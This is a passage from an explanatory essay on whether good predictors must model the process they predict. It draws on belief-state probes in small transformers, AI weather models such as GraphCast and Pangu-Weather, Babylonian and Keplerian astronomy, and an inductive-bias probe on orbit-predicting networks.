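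Pseudorandom generators are a clear example of this problem. They are short programs that turn a secret key into an endless stream of digits resembling coin tosses. A predictor with unlimited computing power could test every possible key against the first few hundred digits, find the right one and predict the rest with certainty. But if the generator is secure, any feasible predictor will continue to have a loss of about 1 bit per digit, however much data it sees.

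Premise 3 therefore needs another qualification. A network could predict as well as any feasible system without tracking the state of the process, because for some processes no feasible system can track it. Ordinary writing contains milder cases, such as the ammonia level, which the model has to infer but the doctor just copies down.

### Compression and short programs

The loss decomposition also applies to compression. A million symbols from the two-state source compress to about 678,000 bits with the ideal predictor, and to about 11,000 bits more with a predictor that remembers only the last symbol.

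Another approach to compression looks for the shortest program that prints the data exactly. As Shalizi and Crutchfield explain, a short program can print any number of digits of π, but no program for a truly random string is much shorter than the string itself. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a method of prediction. It uses every program that could have produced the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If a program of K bits can describe the generating process, the method's total excess loss is at most about K bits, however long the data continue.

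This guarantee is strong, but no computer can carry out the full method, because no general procedure can determine which programs will ever produce an output. Shalizi and Crutchfield add that the shortest program may need enormous amounts of time and storage. The shortest program also need not resemble the mechanism that made the data. For example, Kelvin's sum of oscillations describes a port's tides much more briefly than a description of the water's motion would.

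### Belief states in trained networks

The theory gives researchers something definite to look for inside a network. If they know how a source works, they can calculate the ideal belief state after any sequence of tokens. After seeing token x, the observer updates each belief by the rule

new belief in state j ∝ Σᵢ (old belief in state i) × P(emit x and move to j | state i)

and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Because the method requires a fully known source, these experiments use small networks and artificial data.

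Shai and colleagues quote Sutskever's claim about next-token prediction and call it a natural intuition that nobody had made formal. They first trained a transformer on a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three possible tokens. A belief about which state the source is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The ideal beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal in this triangle. The researchers fitted a linear function from the 64 activation values at the network's last layer to the ideal beliefs, and the function's outputs formed a clearly recognisable version of the fractal.

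A linear function of 64 numbers might have produced the pattern by itself, so the researchers ran several checks. The pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. A function fitted to 20% of the cases also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the function placed every point in the middle of the triangle.

Mess3 is still a fairly weak test, because the correct probabilities for its next token already determine the belief state. Any accurate predictor has to carry that information in its output, so the representation would not be *emergent* in Li and colleagues' sense. A second source in the same paper emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It is a more informative test because many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next bit.

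The researchers could not recover these beliefs from the last layer, but they could from all the layers together. They also found that pasts with similar ideal beliefs had similar representations in the network, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Similarity in next-bit probabilities matched the representations less closely, with an R² of 0.31. The network had retained information about the future beyond the next token, although it was trained to predict only one token at a time.

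### More than the next step requires

Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026), in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, examine why a network might retain extra information. Their data are random walks on a square grid, written as lists of moves (left, right, up and down). Each walk has 20 steps and must finish at a set point. In one version it can finish at either of two points, and in another there are obstacles. The walker's position and the number of steps taken are enough to predict the remaining moves as well as possible, so the order of the earlier moves is irrelevant.

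Small transformers trained on the first eight moves reached the lowest possible loss in all three versions. Three quantities accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in their activity after the first stage of processing: average horizontal movement per step, average vertical movement per step and elapsed time. The networks computed these by representing the four moves as directions, like points on a compass, and averaging them over the walk so far. Later stages turned the result into probabilities for the next move.

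The obstacles made it possible to test whether the networks tracked more than they needed to predict the next move. At three points on the grid, the walker can go only up or down, with equal chances, but the longer-term future differs from one point to another. The transformers distinguished these points, although a network could predict the next move without doing so. Some networks trained on Othello, by contrast, appear to merge boards that allow the same moves.

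Brenner and colleagues attribute this to the network's design, since a transformer can calculate an average position with very little computation. They also trained 60 recurrent networks, which reached the same loss. The position was necessarily recoverable from these networks too, because a recurrent network that lost it would make mistakes later. But it was mixed with other information and did not form a separate stage. Networks that predict equally well can therefore differ greatly in how easy it is to find their model of the world.

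The grid is easier than the two-state source in that each move determines the new position, so the predictor never has to infer a hidden state from ambiguous evidence.

### Keeping track of many things at once

A text may depend on dozens of hidden conditions, such as the state of a patient's liver, a doctor's habits and a hospital's rules. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Five conditions with three possible values each have 243 combinations, and storing a probability for every combination takes 242 numbers, because the last follows from the fact that probabilities add up to 1. Tracking the five conditions separately takes only two numbers each, or ten in total.

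In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested whether a transformer tracks independent sources separately or jointly. They ran five sources side by side and merged their outputs into a single token, one of 432 possibilities. Nothing in the tokens showed that the data had five parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, close to the ten needed for separate tracking. The result was similar in larger networks with ample room for the 242 dimensions needed for joint tracking. Recurrent networks also tended to track the sources separately, though less cleanly.

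A predictor can track the sources separately without losing accuracy as long as each token leaves its beliefs about them independent. To break this condition, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. The networks still began by tracking the sources separately, even though this made their predictions worse. With 20% of the tokens randomised, they mostly continued to do so. With more noise, they gradually added dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

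Medical reports would often break the condition too. If a patient shows every sign of liver failure and the doctor writes "normal", then either the ammonia level is normal or the doctor misread the slip, and evidence against one explanation makes the other more likely. A predictor that kept separate estimates for the patient and the doctor would miss this connection. These experiments suggest that a trained network may well start out with separate estimates, which is a specific reason to expect good predictors to fall short of the ideal.

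Ehrlich and colleagues studied sources that influence each other. They trained transformers on the combined output of two artificial agents, each reacting to the other, and recovered a separate belief about each agent almost perfectly. To test whether the network used these beliefs, they replaced its belief about one agent with one from a different history and left its belief about the other unchanged. In the main experiment, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer with the altered belief would predict. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone can give, although the method did not work for every process they tried.

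Tracking the agents separately became harder when Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's actions from the transformers. For the processes in this test, an ideal observer who saw everything needed 8 dimensions, while one who saw only part needed about 22, because uncertainty about each agent now depended on uncertainty about the other. The transformers' activity also rose from an average of 16 dimensions to 27. Written text leaves out most of what people do and say to one another, so a text predictor is usually like the observer who saw only part.

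## Weather forecasting with and without the equations of motion

The networks in those experiments predicted sources that researchers had built. The atmosphere is far larger and messier, but physicists know the main equations that govern it, and forecasters have tried to predict it both with and without them. Weather is often used to illustrate the claim that accurate prediction requires a model, and these two approaches mean it can also test that claim.

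### From persistence to the equations

The simplest way to forecast is *persistence*, which predicts that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. *Climatology* predicts the average for the place and date. Persistence does better over a few hours and climatology over a few weeks. Neither models how weather develops, and forecasters use both as baselines that a serious method has to beat.

Another method is to search the records for a day that looked like today and predict whatever followed it. Meteorologists call such a day an *analogue*. Edward Lorenz, one of the founders of chaos theory, searched five years of twice-daily data for the Northern Hemisphere in the 1960s and found plenty of mediocre analogues but no good ones. Mediocre analogues are of limited use because, as *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case* explains, small differences between two states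 of the ocean and atmosphere often grow quickly into large ones.

Van Den Dool (1994), in *Searching for analogues, how long must we wait?*, estimated that forecasters would need about 10³⁰ years of data to find two atmospheric states that matched to within observational error over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere. The figure is so large because the chances of matching independent quantities multiply. As an invented example, suppose that 33 independent numbers describe the weather and that each has a one in ten chance of matching on any given day. All 33 would then match about once in 10³³ days, or roughly 3 × 10³⁰ years. The wait grows exponentially with the number of quantities that must match. Van Den Dool noted that forecasters could still find analogues for small areas, or build an artificial one by combining several past patterns.

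The alternative was to calculate the weather, using a method the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922). He divided the map into cells, used the equations for moving air to work out how fast the pressure and wind in each cell were changing, and stepped the whole pattern forward in time. His one trial forecast took weeks of arithmetic and was badly wrong. It predicted that the pressure over part of Germany would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, when it barely changed. His starting winds and pressures were slightly out of balance, and the equations turned the imbalance into large, fast-moving waves.

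In 1950 Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann made the first successful computer forecasts, on the ENIAC. Their model contained less physics than Richardson's. It used a much simpler equation for the flow at a single level of the atmosphere, which left out the fast waves. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute.

Over the following decades, faster computers and better observations let forecasters restore much of the omitted physics, and forecasts steadily improved. This is good evidence for the weakest conclusion, that modelling can improve prediction. A physical model also looked like the only way to forecast well, because forecasting from analogues would have needed 10³⁰ years of records.

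### Learning the step from records

AI weather models replace the equations with a neural network. If x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, the network learns a function F such that

x(t + Δt) ≈ F(x(t))

where the time step Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. Developers show the network pairs of states from about 40 years of records and adjust its parameters to reduce its errors. To forecast ten days ahead, they feed each output back in as the next input. Nobody gives the network the equations.

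Google DeepMind's GraphCast, one of the best-known machine-learning weather models, represents the state of the atmosphere with 227 quantities at each of about a million points, or about 236 million numbers. It takes in two states, six hours apart, and calculates the next. Its training data contain nearly 60,000 states, but the network has only 36.7 million parameters, so it can't store even one state number for number and isn't forecasting by looking up past days.

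Networks of this kind now beat the best physics-based models on many standard measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses why the estimate of 10³⁰ years was such a poor guide. The estimate was based on forecasting by finding the nearest match in the records, whereas a neural network fits a smooth function and can therefore handle states unlike any recorded. Networks also learn from similar events in other parts of the world. GraphCast's design encourages this by applying the same rule at each of the 40,962 points on its internal mesh, so every recorded state supplies thousands of examples of how a patch of air responds to its surroundings.

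The estimate was right about whole-hemisphere analogues, but a physical model was not the only alternative to them. Similarly, a language model can't be Block's lookup table, but that doesn't mean it must represent causes.

These networks still depend on the equations, however. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, point out that their training data usually come from a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes the most common one, ERA5, by running a physics-based model and continually correcting it with observations. Most AI models also need a physics-based model to turn today's scattered measurements into a complete starting state. A few newer systems, such as Aardvark Weather, forecast directly from observations, but Beucler and colleagues note that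 even these rely on observational products with some physical modelling built in.

Weather networks have two advantages over a text predictor. The equations of motion have already shaped their training data, and they receive something close to the full state of the atmosphere, whereas a text predictor given a medical report has to infer the state of the liver. Most of the difficulty in predicting weather is learning how the state changes.

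### Physics inside GraphCast

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) examined GraphCast's internal activity halfway through its 16 layers. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes this activity as a combination of a few patterns, or *features*, chosen from a large set. It described the 512 values at each mesh point using at most 32 of 4,096 features. Many of the features were meaningful to a meteorologist, although nothing in the procedure favours such features. Some followed day and night or the seasons, and others marked heavy rain, long bands of moist air or tropical cyclones.

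Two of GraphCast's features followed the extent of sea ice in the Arctic and the Antarctic. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, but it may have inferred the ice from its effect on the air above. MacMillan and Ouellette stress that they found only a correlation. Sea ice grows and shrinks with the seasons, so a feature that responded to cold polar air would also follow it fairly well. As a control, they repeated the analysis on a copy of GraphCast with random parameters. Its features also had daily and yearly rhythms, which must have come from the data, but they were mostly tied to fixed regions and less related to the weather.

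The cyclone feature scored 0.48 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with a map of real cyclones, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. It also allowed a stronger test, in which the researchers changed the feature's strength while GraphCast was forecasting Hurricane Ida, which struck Louisiana in 2021. They multiplied it by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at each of the 40 steps in a ten-day forecast. Larger factors strengthened the hurricane and smaller ones weakened it. Except at the highest setting, the storm kept to roughly the same path and died out over land.

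A real hurricane can't have just any combination of wind and pressure. Around its eye, the inward push from the pressure difference roughly balances the outward tendency of the circling air and the effect of the Earth's rotation:

g × ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f v

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the eye, v the speed of the circling wind, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a number that depends on latitude. For a wind of 50 metres per second, 50 kilometres from the eye at Ida's latitude, a 10% increase in speed requires a pressure gradient about 20% steeper, because the largest term depends on the square of the speed. A network that scaled up everything about the storm by the same proportion would break this balance. GraphCast's altered hurricanes kept the balance at moderate settings, but at the highest setting the storm changed uncontrollably and became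 unphysical.

GraphCast passes the first two of the four tests for a model, at least for cyclones. Researchers can detect a cyclone in its internal activity, and altering the activity that represents it changes the forecast in the right way. This supports a limited form of the strongest conclusion, that actual good predictors contain a model of the causes. It is limited because, as MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge, the later layers may have restored the balance themselves. The experiment would then be weaker evidence about the cyclone feature than about GraphCast's general tendency to produce realistic weather. They also did not test whether the network represents what makes a hurricane strengthen, such as a warmer sea.

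Later work complicates the idea of a single cyclone feature. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer and compared their features with 205 cyclones. A storm's position, strength and pressure pattern each corresponded to several features. The features differed between autoencoders, but their overall arrangement recurred. In the deeper layers, the feature that best matched a cyclone's position matched its position six hours later more closely than its current position. One would expect this if GraphCast moves the storm forward as it computes, but these results are also correlations.

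Other tests have given less favourable results. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) replaces some of a model's predicted fields with the true ones at each step and measures how the rest of the forecast responds. If the model has learned how the variables affect one another, correcting some should improve its predictions of the others. The strength of these links differed between the tropics and higher latitudes. In *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026) studied how large atmospheric waves affect the winds high above the Arctic over the following days. GraphCast, FengWu and Huawei's Pangu-Weather each departed from the real relationships in a different way, and their ordinary forecast errors didn't reveal this. The researchers point out that low error doesn't identify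 which relationships a network has learned.

### The missing butterfly effect

Meteorologists often use the phrase *butterfly effect* to mean that useful forecasts have a time limit that reducing the initial error cannot extend indefinitely. This is a stronger claim than the popular one, that small causes can have large consequences. In a simple chaotic system, errors grow at the same rate whatever their size. If they double every two days, each thousandfold reduction in the initial error extends useful forecasts by about 20 days. Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere is harder to predict than this. Small errors grow faster than large ones, because small eddies and clouds change faster than large weather systems, and the errors then spread to larger scales. Each improvement in the observations therefore extends the forecast by less than the last. If successive improvements added four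 days, then two, then one, and so on, the total gain would never exceed eight days.

To test for this effect, researchers start several forecasts from almost identical states and measure how quickly the winds diverge. In the physics-based models that Hassanzadeh and colleagues examined, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In standard AI models, small differences grew slowly and at the same rate whatever their size. The AI models are still chaotic, but only in the simple sense that small differences grow over time.

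In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) studied four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread to larger scales over time, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. The three purely learned models also did not reproduce the real atmosphere's transfer of energy from small scales to large. The fourth, NeuralGCM, which has some physical equations built in, did. These results come from forecasts started on a single date in June 2021.

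The missing effect makes almost no difference to an ordinary forecast, because real observations are never accurate enough for the smallest errors to matter. It would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to pay for better satellites. Going by an AI model, they would conclude that more accurate observations can extend the range of forecasts indefinitely. If Lorenz was right, that is false, and a model that predicts the weather well is wrong about what would happen if people improved their observations.

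### Forecasting the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run backwards, predicting each state from the one after it. On ERA5 data, the backward network stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past, and a forward network of the same design stayed skilful for 9.1 days into the future. A prediction counted as skilful if its departures from normal, in a standard measure of the flow about five kilometres up, had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones.

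The equations of motion can't be used to work out earlier weather from later weather, because friction and mixing smooth out differences, and running the equations backwards magnifies them. Heat in a metal bar is a simple example. If a ripple in the temperature shrinks to half its height in an hour, a ripple half as long shrinks to a sixteenth of its height, and one a quarter as long to 1/65,536. Running the hour backwards multiplies any error in the shortest ripple by 65,536, so even rounding errors soon swamp everything else. For this reason, Hassanzadeh and colleagues say that skilful "backcasting" appears to violate the second law of thermodynamics.

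A network can get round this by learning which kinds of weather usually come before which, without reversing any physics. But the result raises the suspicion, which the paper discusses, that these networks learn weather as one might learn a video, which plays backwards as easily as forwards. The paper rejects this as a full description because other studies have shown that AI models learn aspects of atmospheric dynamics. Its backward networks were also consistently worse than its forward ones, particularly in the tropics, where the atmosphere is least reversible.

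A generated weather history can be plausible and still miss the mechanism. In *Extremes on Rewind*, Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026) used a model that generates 66 hours of weather all at once, as a video generator does, to produce 1,000 histories ending in the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021. The real heat built up rapidly. In all 1,000 generated histories, the region was already too warm at the start, by between about 0.4 and 5.8 °C, and then stayed hot. The generated heatwaves were therefore largely a continuation of earlier heat, though the model had not been trained specifically for this task.

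### Why less detail gives better forecasts

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing butterfly effect, the backcasting and the accuracy of AI forecasts to *coarse-grained* training data, which leave out small and fast processes. ERA5 does not represent individual clouds, and a network with a 24-hour step gets no data from between those steps.

To test this explanation, they used the Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations in which 8 slow variables, representing large weather systems, interact with 256 small, fast ones. They trained 12 networks of identical design on data with different amounts of detail. The networks trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, behaved like real AI weather models in that they forecast well, could predict the past and had no butterfly effect. Those trained on all the variables at the shortest interval behaved like the true system, in that their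 backward predictions diverged and tiny errors grew rapidly, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

Pangu-Weather allowed a test on real weather, because Huawei had already trained versions with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step became shorter, small errors began to grow in a way that resembled the butterfly effect, and the period of skilful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Part of this fall may come from running the model more times, since each run can add error. A two-day forecast takes two runs of the 24-hour version but 48 of the 1-hour version. The error growth was also not entirely realistic. In physics-based models errors grow fastest near rain, but in Pangu-Weather they did not always do so, and the researchers do not call the growth the real butterfly effect.

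The proposed mechanism is that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of clouds and eddies on larger weather systems without representing them individually. Representing them would add their fast-growing errors to the forecast. Kelvin's tide-predicting machine used a similar simplification, reducing the shape of a harbour to two fixed numbers for each wheel, and the ENIAC forecast used another, leaving out the fast waves.

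Among these versions of Pangu-Weather, the best forecaster behaves least like the atmosphere, which counts against Sutskever's claim that the more accurately a network predicts, the more faithfully it represents the process. The result doesn't contradict the theorem about perfect predictors, though. More information never makes an ideal predictor worse on average, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. In the Lorenz experiment, the networks that saw everything did worse, so they were some way from ideal. They had learned to predict one short step, and small errors compounded when they repeated it. The same experiment offers some support for the argument, since networks of a fixed design learned more of the true process when their training data contained more traces of it.

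### The dispute over record-breaking weather

An analogue method can never forecast a temperature above the local record, because it relies on past days at that place and none of them was hotter. Forecasts based on the equations of motion have no such limit. If AI models have learned something like the equations, they should also be able to forecast record-breaking temperatures.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes the first global study of how well AI models forecast record-breaking weather, published by Zhongwei Zhang and three colleagues in *Science Advances* in 2026. Zhang's team compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records would be broken and by how much, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider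 margin. The team concluded that these models have a built-in difficulty with conditions outside their training data.

Critics replied that the comparison was unfair. The AI models in the study each give a single forecast, and training them to minimise squared error makes them predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be 38 °C or 42 °C, and the record is 41 °C. The expected squared error is 4 for a forecast of 40 °C and 8 for a forecast of 42 °C. Even a network with the correct probabilities will therefore forecast 40 °C, despite the 50% chance of a new record. A physics-based model produces one possible outcome, so it will sometimes forecast 42 °C.

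A better test uses an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts meant to cover the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, on land temperatures in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were above every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. When London broke its July record on 19 July, the temperature was above every member of the physics-based forecast made 12 hours earlier, but the AI ensembles gave it a substantial probability.

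Wessel and colleagues also tried a simple statistical correction, which adjusts the average and spread of the physics-based ensemble using its past errors. This cut the ensemble's misses to 9–16%, about the same as WeatherNext 2, though partly by predicting records too often. Much of the original failure therefore came from the ensemble being too cool and too narrow, so the AI models' fewer misses are weak evidence that they represent heat better than the equations do. On a score that also penalises false alarms, WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than the uncorrected ensemble three days ahead, and the corrected ensemble was 14% better.

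The result also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818 records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. Against ERA5, the AI models lost much of their advantage and fell behind on some measures. Against data from 5,778 weather stations, they led again, but by a smaller margin. There, 50–52% of records were above every AI forecast and 62–63% were above every physics-based forecast. The study covers one variable in one year.

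Van Velthoven and colleagues likewise found that the four AI ensembles they tested beat the physics-based one on heat and cold. The advantage on heat grew as temperatures rose further above the old record, but the advantage on wind shrank as the records became more extreme.

The choice of score explains much of the remaining disagreement. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three single-forecast AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model. The physics-based model usually did best on scores that counted only occasions when a record was broken. These scores ignore false alarms, so they reward predicting extremes every day. The AI models generally did better on scores that include false alarms, but those scores can penalise a false alarm more than a miss. With a record of 40 °C, one of them gives a penalty of 1 for forecasting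 39 °C when the temperature reaches 41 °C, and 3 for forecasting 41 °C when it reaches 39 °C. The AI models mostly missed records and the physics-based model mostly raised false alarms, so the choice of penalty could determine which model scores best.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), an earlier study from the same group by Biegert, Allen and colleagues, applied the same statistical correction to single forecasts from both kinds of model before scoring them. In most settings, the corrected AI forecasts carried more information about extremes, including records. Together, these studies make it hard to maintain that AI models can't forecast beyond local records. But they compare only outputs, and the statistical correction has already shown that a system can improve its score for records without any new physics.

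### Storms stronger than any in the training data

To test whether a network can predict weather it was never trained on, researchers have to remove all examples of that weather from the training data. Choosing a local record is not enough, because a record temperature in London may not be new to a network trained on hotter days in Madrid. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained a network called FourCastNet without any cyclones of categories 3 to 5 and tested it on category 5 storms. It forecast ordinary weather as well as before but could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the network could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from storms in other basins.

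This result counts against the strongest conclusion. The same equations govern category 2 and category 5 hurricanes, so a network that had learned them from weaker storms should have been able to extrapolate to stronger ones. What FourCastNet learned about cyclones seems to transfer from one ocean to another but not from weak storms to strong ones. FourCastNet is an older network that gives single forecasts, so some of the criticism of Zhang's study may apply here too, but the comparison between its differently trained versions is fair.

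Newer models, trained on all the storms in the record, predict some aspects of cyclones much better than others. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, WeatherNext 2 (under its research name, FGN) predicted the location better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. But the peak winds WeatherNext 2 predicted were too weak. It was trained mostly on ERA5, which also understates the winds in cyclones, so it may have learned the error from that data.

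The same study contains some of the better evidence for learned physics. FGN's training scored each variable at each place separately and never directly rewarded the right combination of wind and pressure. Its storms still showed the same relationship between wind and pressure as ECMWF's analyses, once the researchers allowed for the errors in the storms' overall strength.

Moving between oceans is a small change in geography. Climate scientists can make much larger changes in a physics-based model, for example by flattening a mountain range and calculating what the winds would do. An AI model is trained on only one Earth, with the mountains always in the same place, and could have learned separate patterns for separate regions. Some of GraphCast's features do respond to particular kinds of place, such as rainforests. Climate change raises a similar difficulty, and Beucler and colleagues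 argue that a model can't give credible answers about it unless researchers can vary influences such as greenhouse gases as separate inputs. Many of these influences changed together in the historical record, and a network can forecast next week's weather very well without separating their effects.

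## Predicting the planets with and without a law of gravity

Good matches for today's weather hardly ever turn up in the records, but an eclipse has a good match every 18 years. An eclipse can happen only when a new or full Moon falls close to one of the two points where the Moon's path across the sky crosses the Sun's. The Moon takes 29.53059 days to go from full to full and 27.21222 days to return to the same crossing point, and these periods happen to fit together:

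223 × 29.53059 = 6585.32 days

242 × 27.21222 = 6585.36 days

After about 18 years and 11 days, both cycles are back almost where they started, and a similar eclipse follows. Babylonian astronomers used this period to predict eclipses. The method requires long records and careful counting, but no knowledge of what an eclipse is.

In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the Babylonians to distinguish forecasting from understanding. He and June Goodfield wrote in another book, quoted in Science 2.0's *Prediction vs Understanding*, that the Babylonians made eclipses predictable but "no more intelligible than before". If that is right, people have in fact predicted well without a model of the generating process, whereas Block's lookup table showed only that this was logically possible.

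### Babylonian arithmetic

The Babylonians' methods for the planets make it less clear that they had no model. *Reasoning, Representing, and Modeling in Babylonian Astronomy* (Rochberg, 2018) describes two schemes, now known as System A and System B. Both predicted where in the zodiac a planet would next do something noticeable, such as reappear before dawn. Jupiter reappears about every 399 days, on average 33° further round the zodiac, but the size of the shift varies. System A used a shift of 30° in one zone of the zodiac and 36° in the rest. In System B, the shift grew by 1.8° with each appearance until it reached about 38°, then shrank at the same rate until it reached about 28°.

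Rochberg stresses that neither scheme simulates a planet. The tables list separate events, and the astronomers either ignored Jupiter's position between them or interpolated it. She still counts this as modelling, on a continuum with the work of Ptolemy, Copernicus, Kepler and Newton. She cites the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who defined a model of something as anything a person can use to answer their questions about it, to the extent that they can do so. This definition is very broad, since it would make even Block's table a model.

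Craik's stricter definition requires a model to work like the process in some respect, and the two Babylonian systems meet it to different degrees. System A's fast zone is centred on roughly the part of the sky where Jupiter comes nearest the Sun and moves fastest. System A therefore captured a feature of the orbit in a few constants, much as Kelvin's tide-predicting machine did for harbours. System B is further from the real process, because its shift depends only on how many appearances have gone by. The Babylonians are a good counterexample to the claim that accurate predictors must contain a model of the causes, but a weaker one to the claim that accurate predictors track something about the state of the process.

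### Ptolemy, Kepler and Newton

Jones notes in *The Adaptation of Babylonian Methods in Greek Numerical Astronomy* that historians usually contrast arithmetical Babylonian astronomy with geometrical Greek astronomy. In the second century AD, Ptolemy modelled each planet as moving on a small circle whose centre moved around a larger one. This let astronomers calculate a planet's position on any date, including the weeks when it appears to travel backwards. Because the geometrical models gave the Moon's distance as well as its direction, astronomers could also calculate how much of the Sun it would cover as seen from a particular city.

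Ptolemy fitted his model of the Moon to its direction, which the model predicted fairly well, but it got the Moon's distance badly wrong. It put the Moon nearly twice as far away at some times as at others. If that were true, the Moon would sometimes look almost twice as wide as at other times, but its apparent width varies by about 14%.

Johannes Kepler worked from Tycho Brahe's observations in the early 1600s. The computer scientist Pavel Panchekha points out that the observations gave the position of Mars relative to the Earth, so Kepler had to subtract the Earth's orbit, which he didn't know either. He concluded that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The positions he calculated were accurate enough to predict that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun in November 1631, and Pierre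 Gassendi saw it happen.

Kepler's third law connects two things that Ptolemy had to treat separately, the time T a planet takes to go round (in years) and its average distance a from the Sun (in units of the Earth's distance, called *astronomical units* or AU):

T² = a³

A planet that takes 84 years to orbit the Sun must therefore be about 19.2 AU from it, which is where Uranus is. *Why Aren't There More AlphaFolds?* compares this law with Bode's law, an eighteenth-century rule that gives a planet's distance from its place in the order of planets. Bode's law gives 19.6 AU for Uranus, which was close enough to impress astronomers when William Herschel discovered the planet in 1781. For Neptune it gives 38.8 AU, but the real distance is 30.1 AU. Both rules fitted the planets known before Neptune, so astronomers could not tell from the fit alone which rule would keep working.

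Isaac Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G m₁m₂/r²

Kepler's ellipses follow from this law, and so do the planets' small departures from those ellipses, which occur because the planets also pull on one another. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used unexplained departures in the motion of Uranus to calculate where an unseen planet must be, and Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position.

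Newton's law also predicts the effects of changes that have never happened. Suppose the Sun suddenly became 5% heavier. If we treat the Earth's present orbit as a circle, Newton's law implies that it would become an ellipse reaching about 9% closer to the Sun, and that the year would shorten to about 332 days. Kepler's laws can't give this answer, because T² = a³ holds only for a star with the Sun's present mass.

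For a single planet orbiting a single star, though, Kepler's laws and Newton's laws predict exactly the same positions, which matters for the experiments that follow.

### Ten million simulated solar systems

Kepler described how the planets move, and Newton later explained their motion with a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn that law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and wrote each one as a list of positions at intervals of a week or six months. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering 100 AU, each about 2 million kilometres wide. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.

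The network predicted very well, even for solar systems outside its training data. Its R² was above 0.9999, but a high R² is easy to reach when planets move only a little between observations. It is more informative to compare the network with persistence, which assumes the planet stays put. The network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than persistence's over one step and about 1,000 times smaller over 100 steps.

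To find out what lay behind these predictions, the researchers used their inductive bias probe. Someone who knows mechanics and sees numbers attached to a few orbits will try explaining them by position, speed and mass. The probe checks whether a network does the same:

1. Choose the state that the network is supposed to have learned. Here it was six numbers giving a planet's relative position, its relative velocity and the masses.
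2. Invent a task whose answers depend only on that state, and work out the answers for 100 examples. The researchers used random linear combinations of the six numbers.
3. Train a copy of the network a little further on those examples.
4. Repeat this for 100 invented tasks, and collect every copy's answers for the same set of new inputs.
5. For each pair of inputs, measure how far apart the copies' answers are on average:

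   d(x₁, x₂) = average over tasks of [m(x₁) − m(x₂)]²

   where m(x) is a copy's answer for input x.
6. Do the same with an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the two sets of distances.

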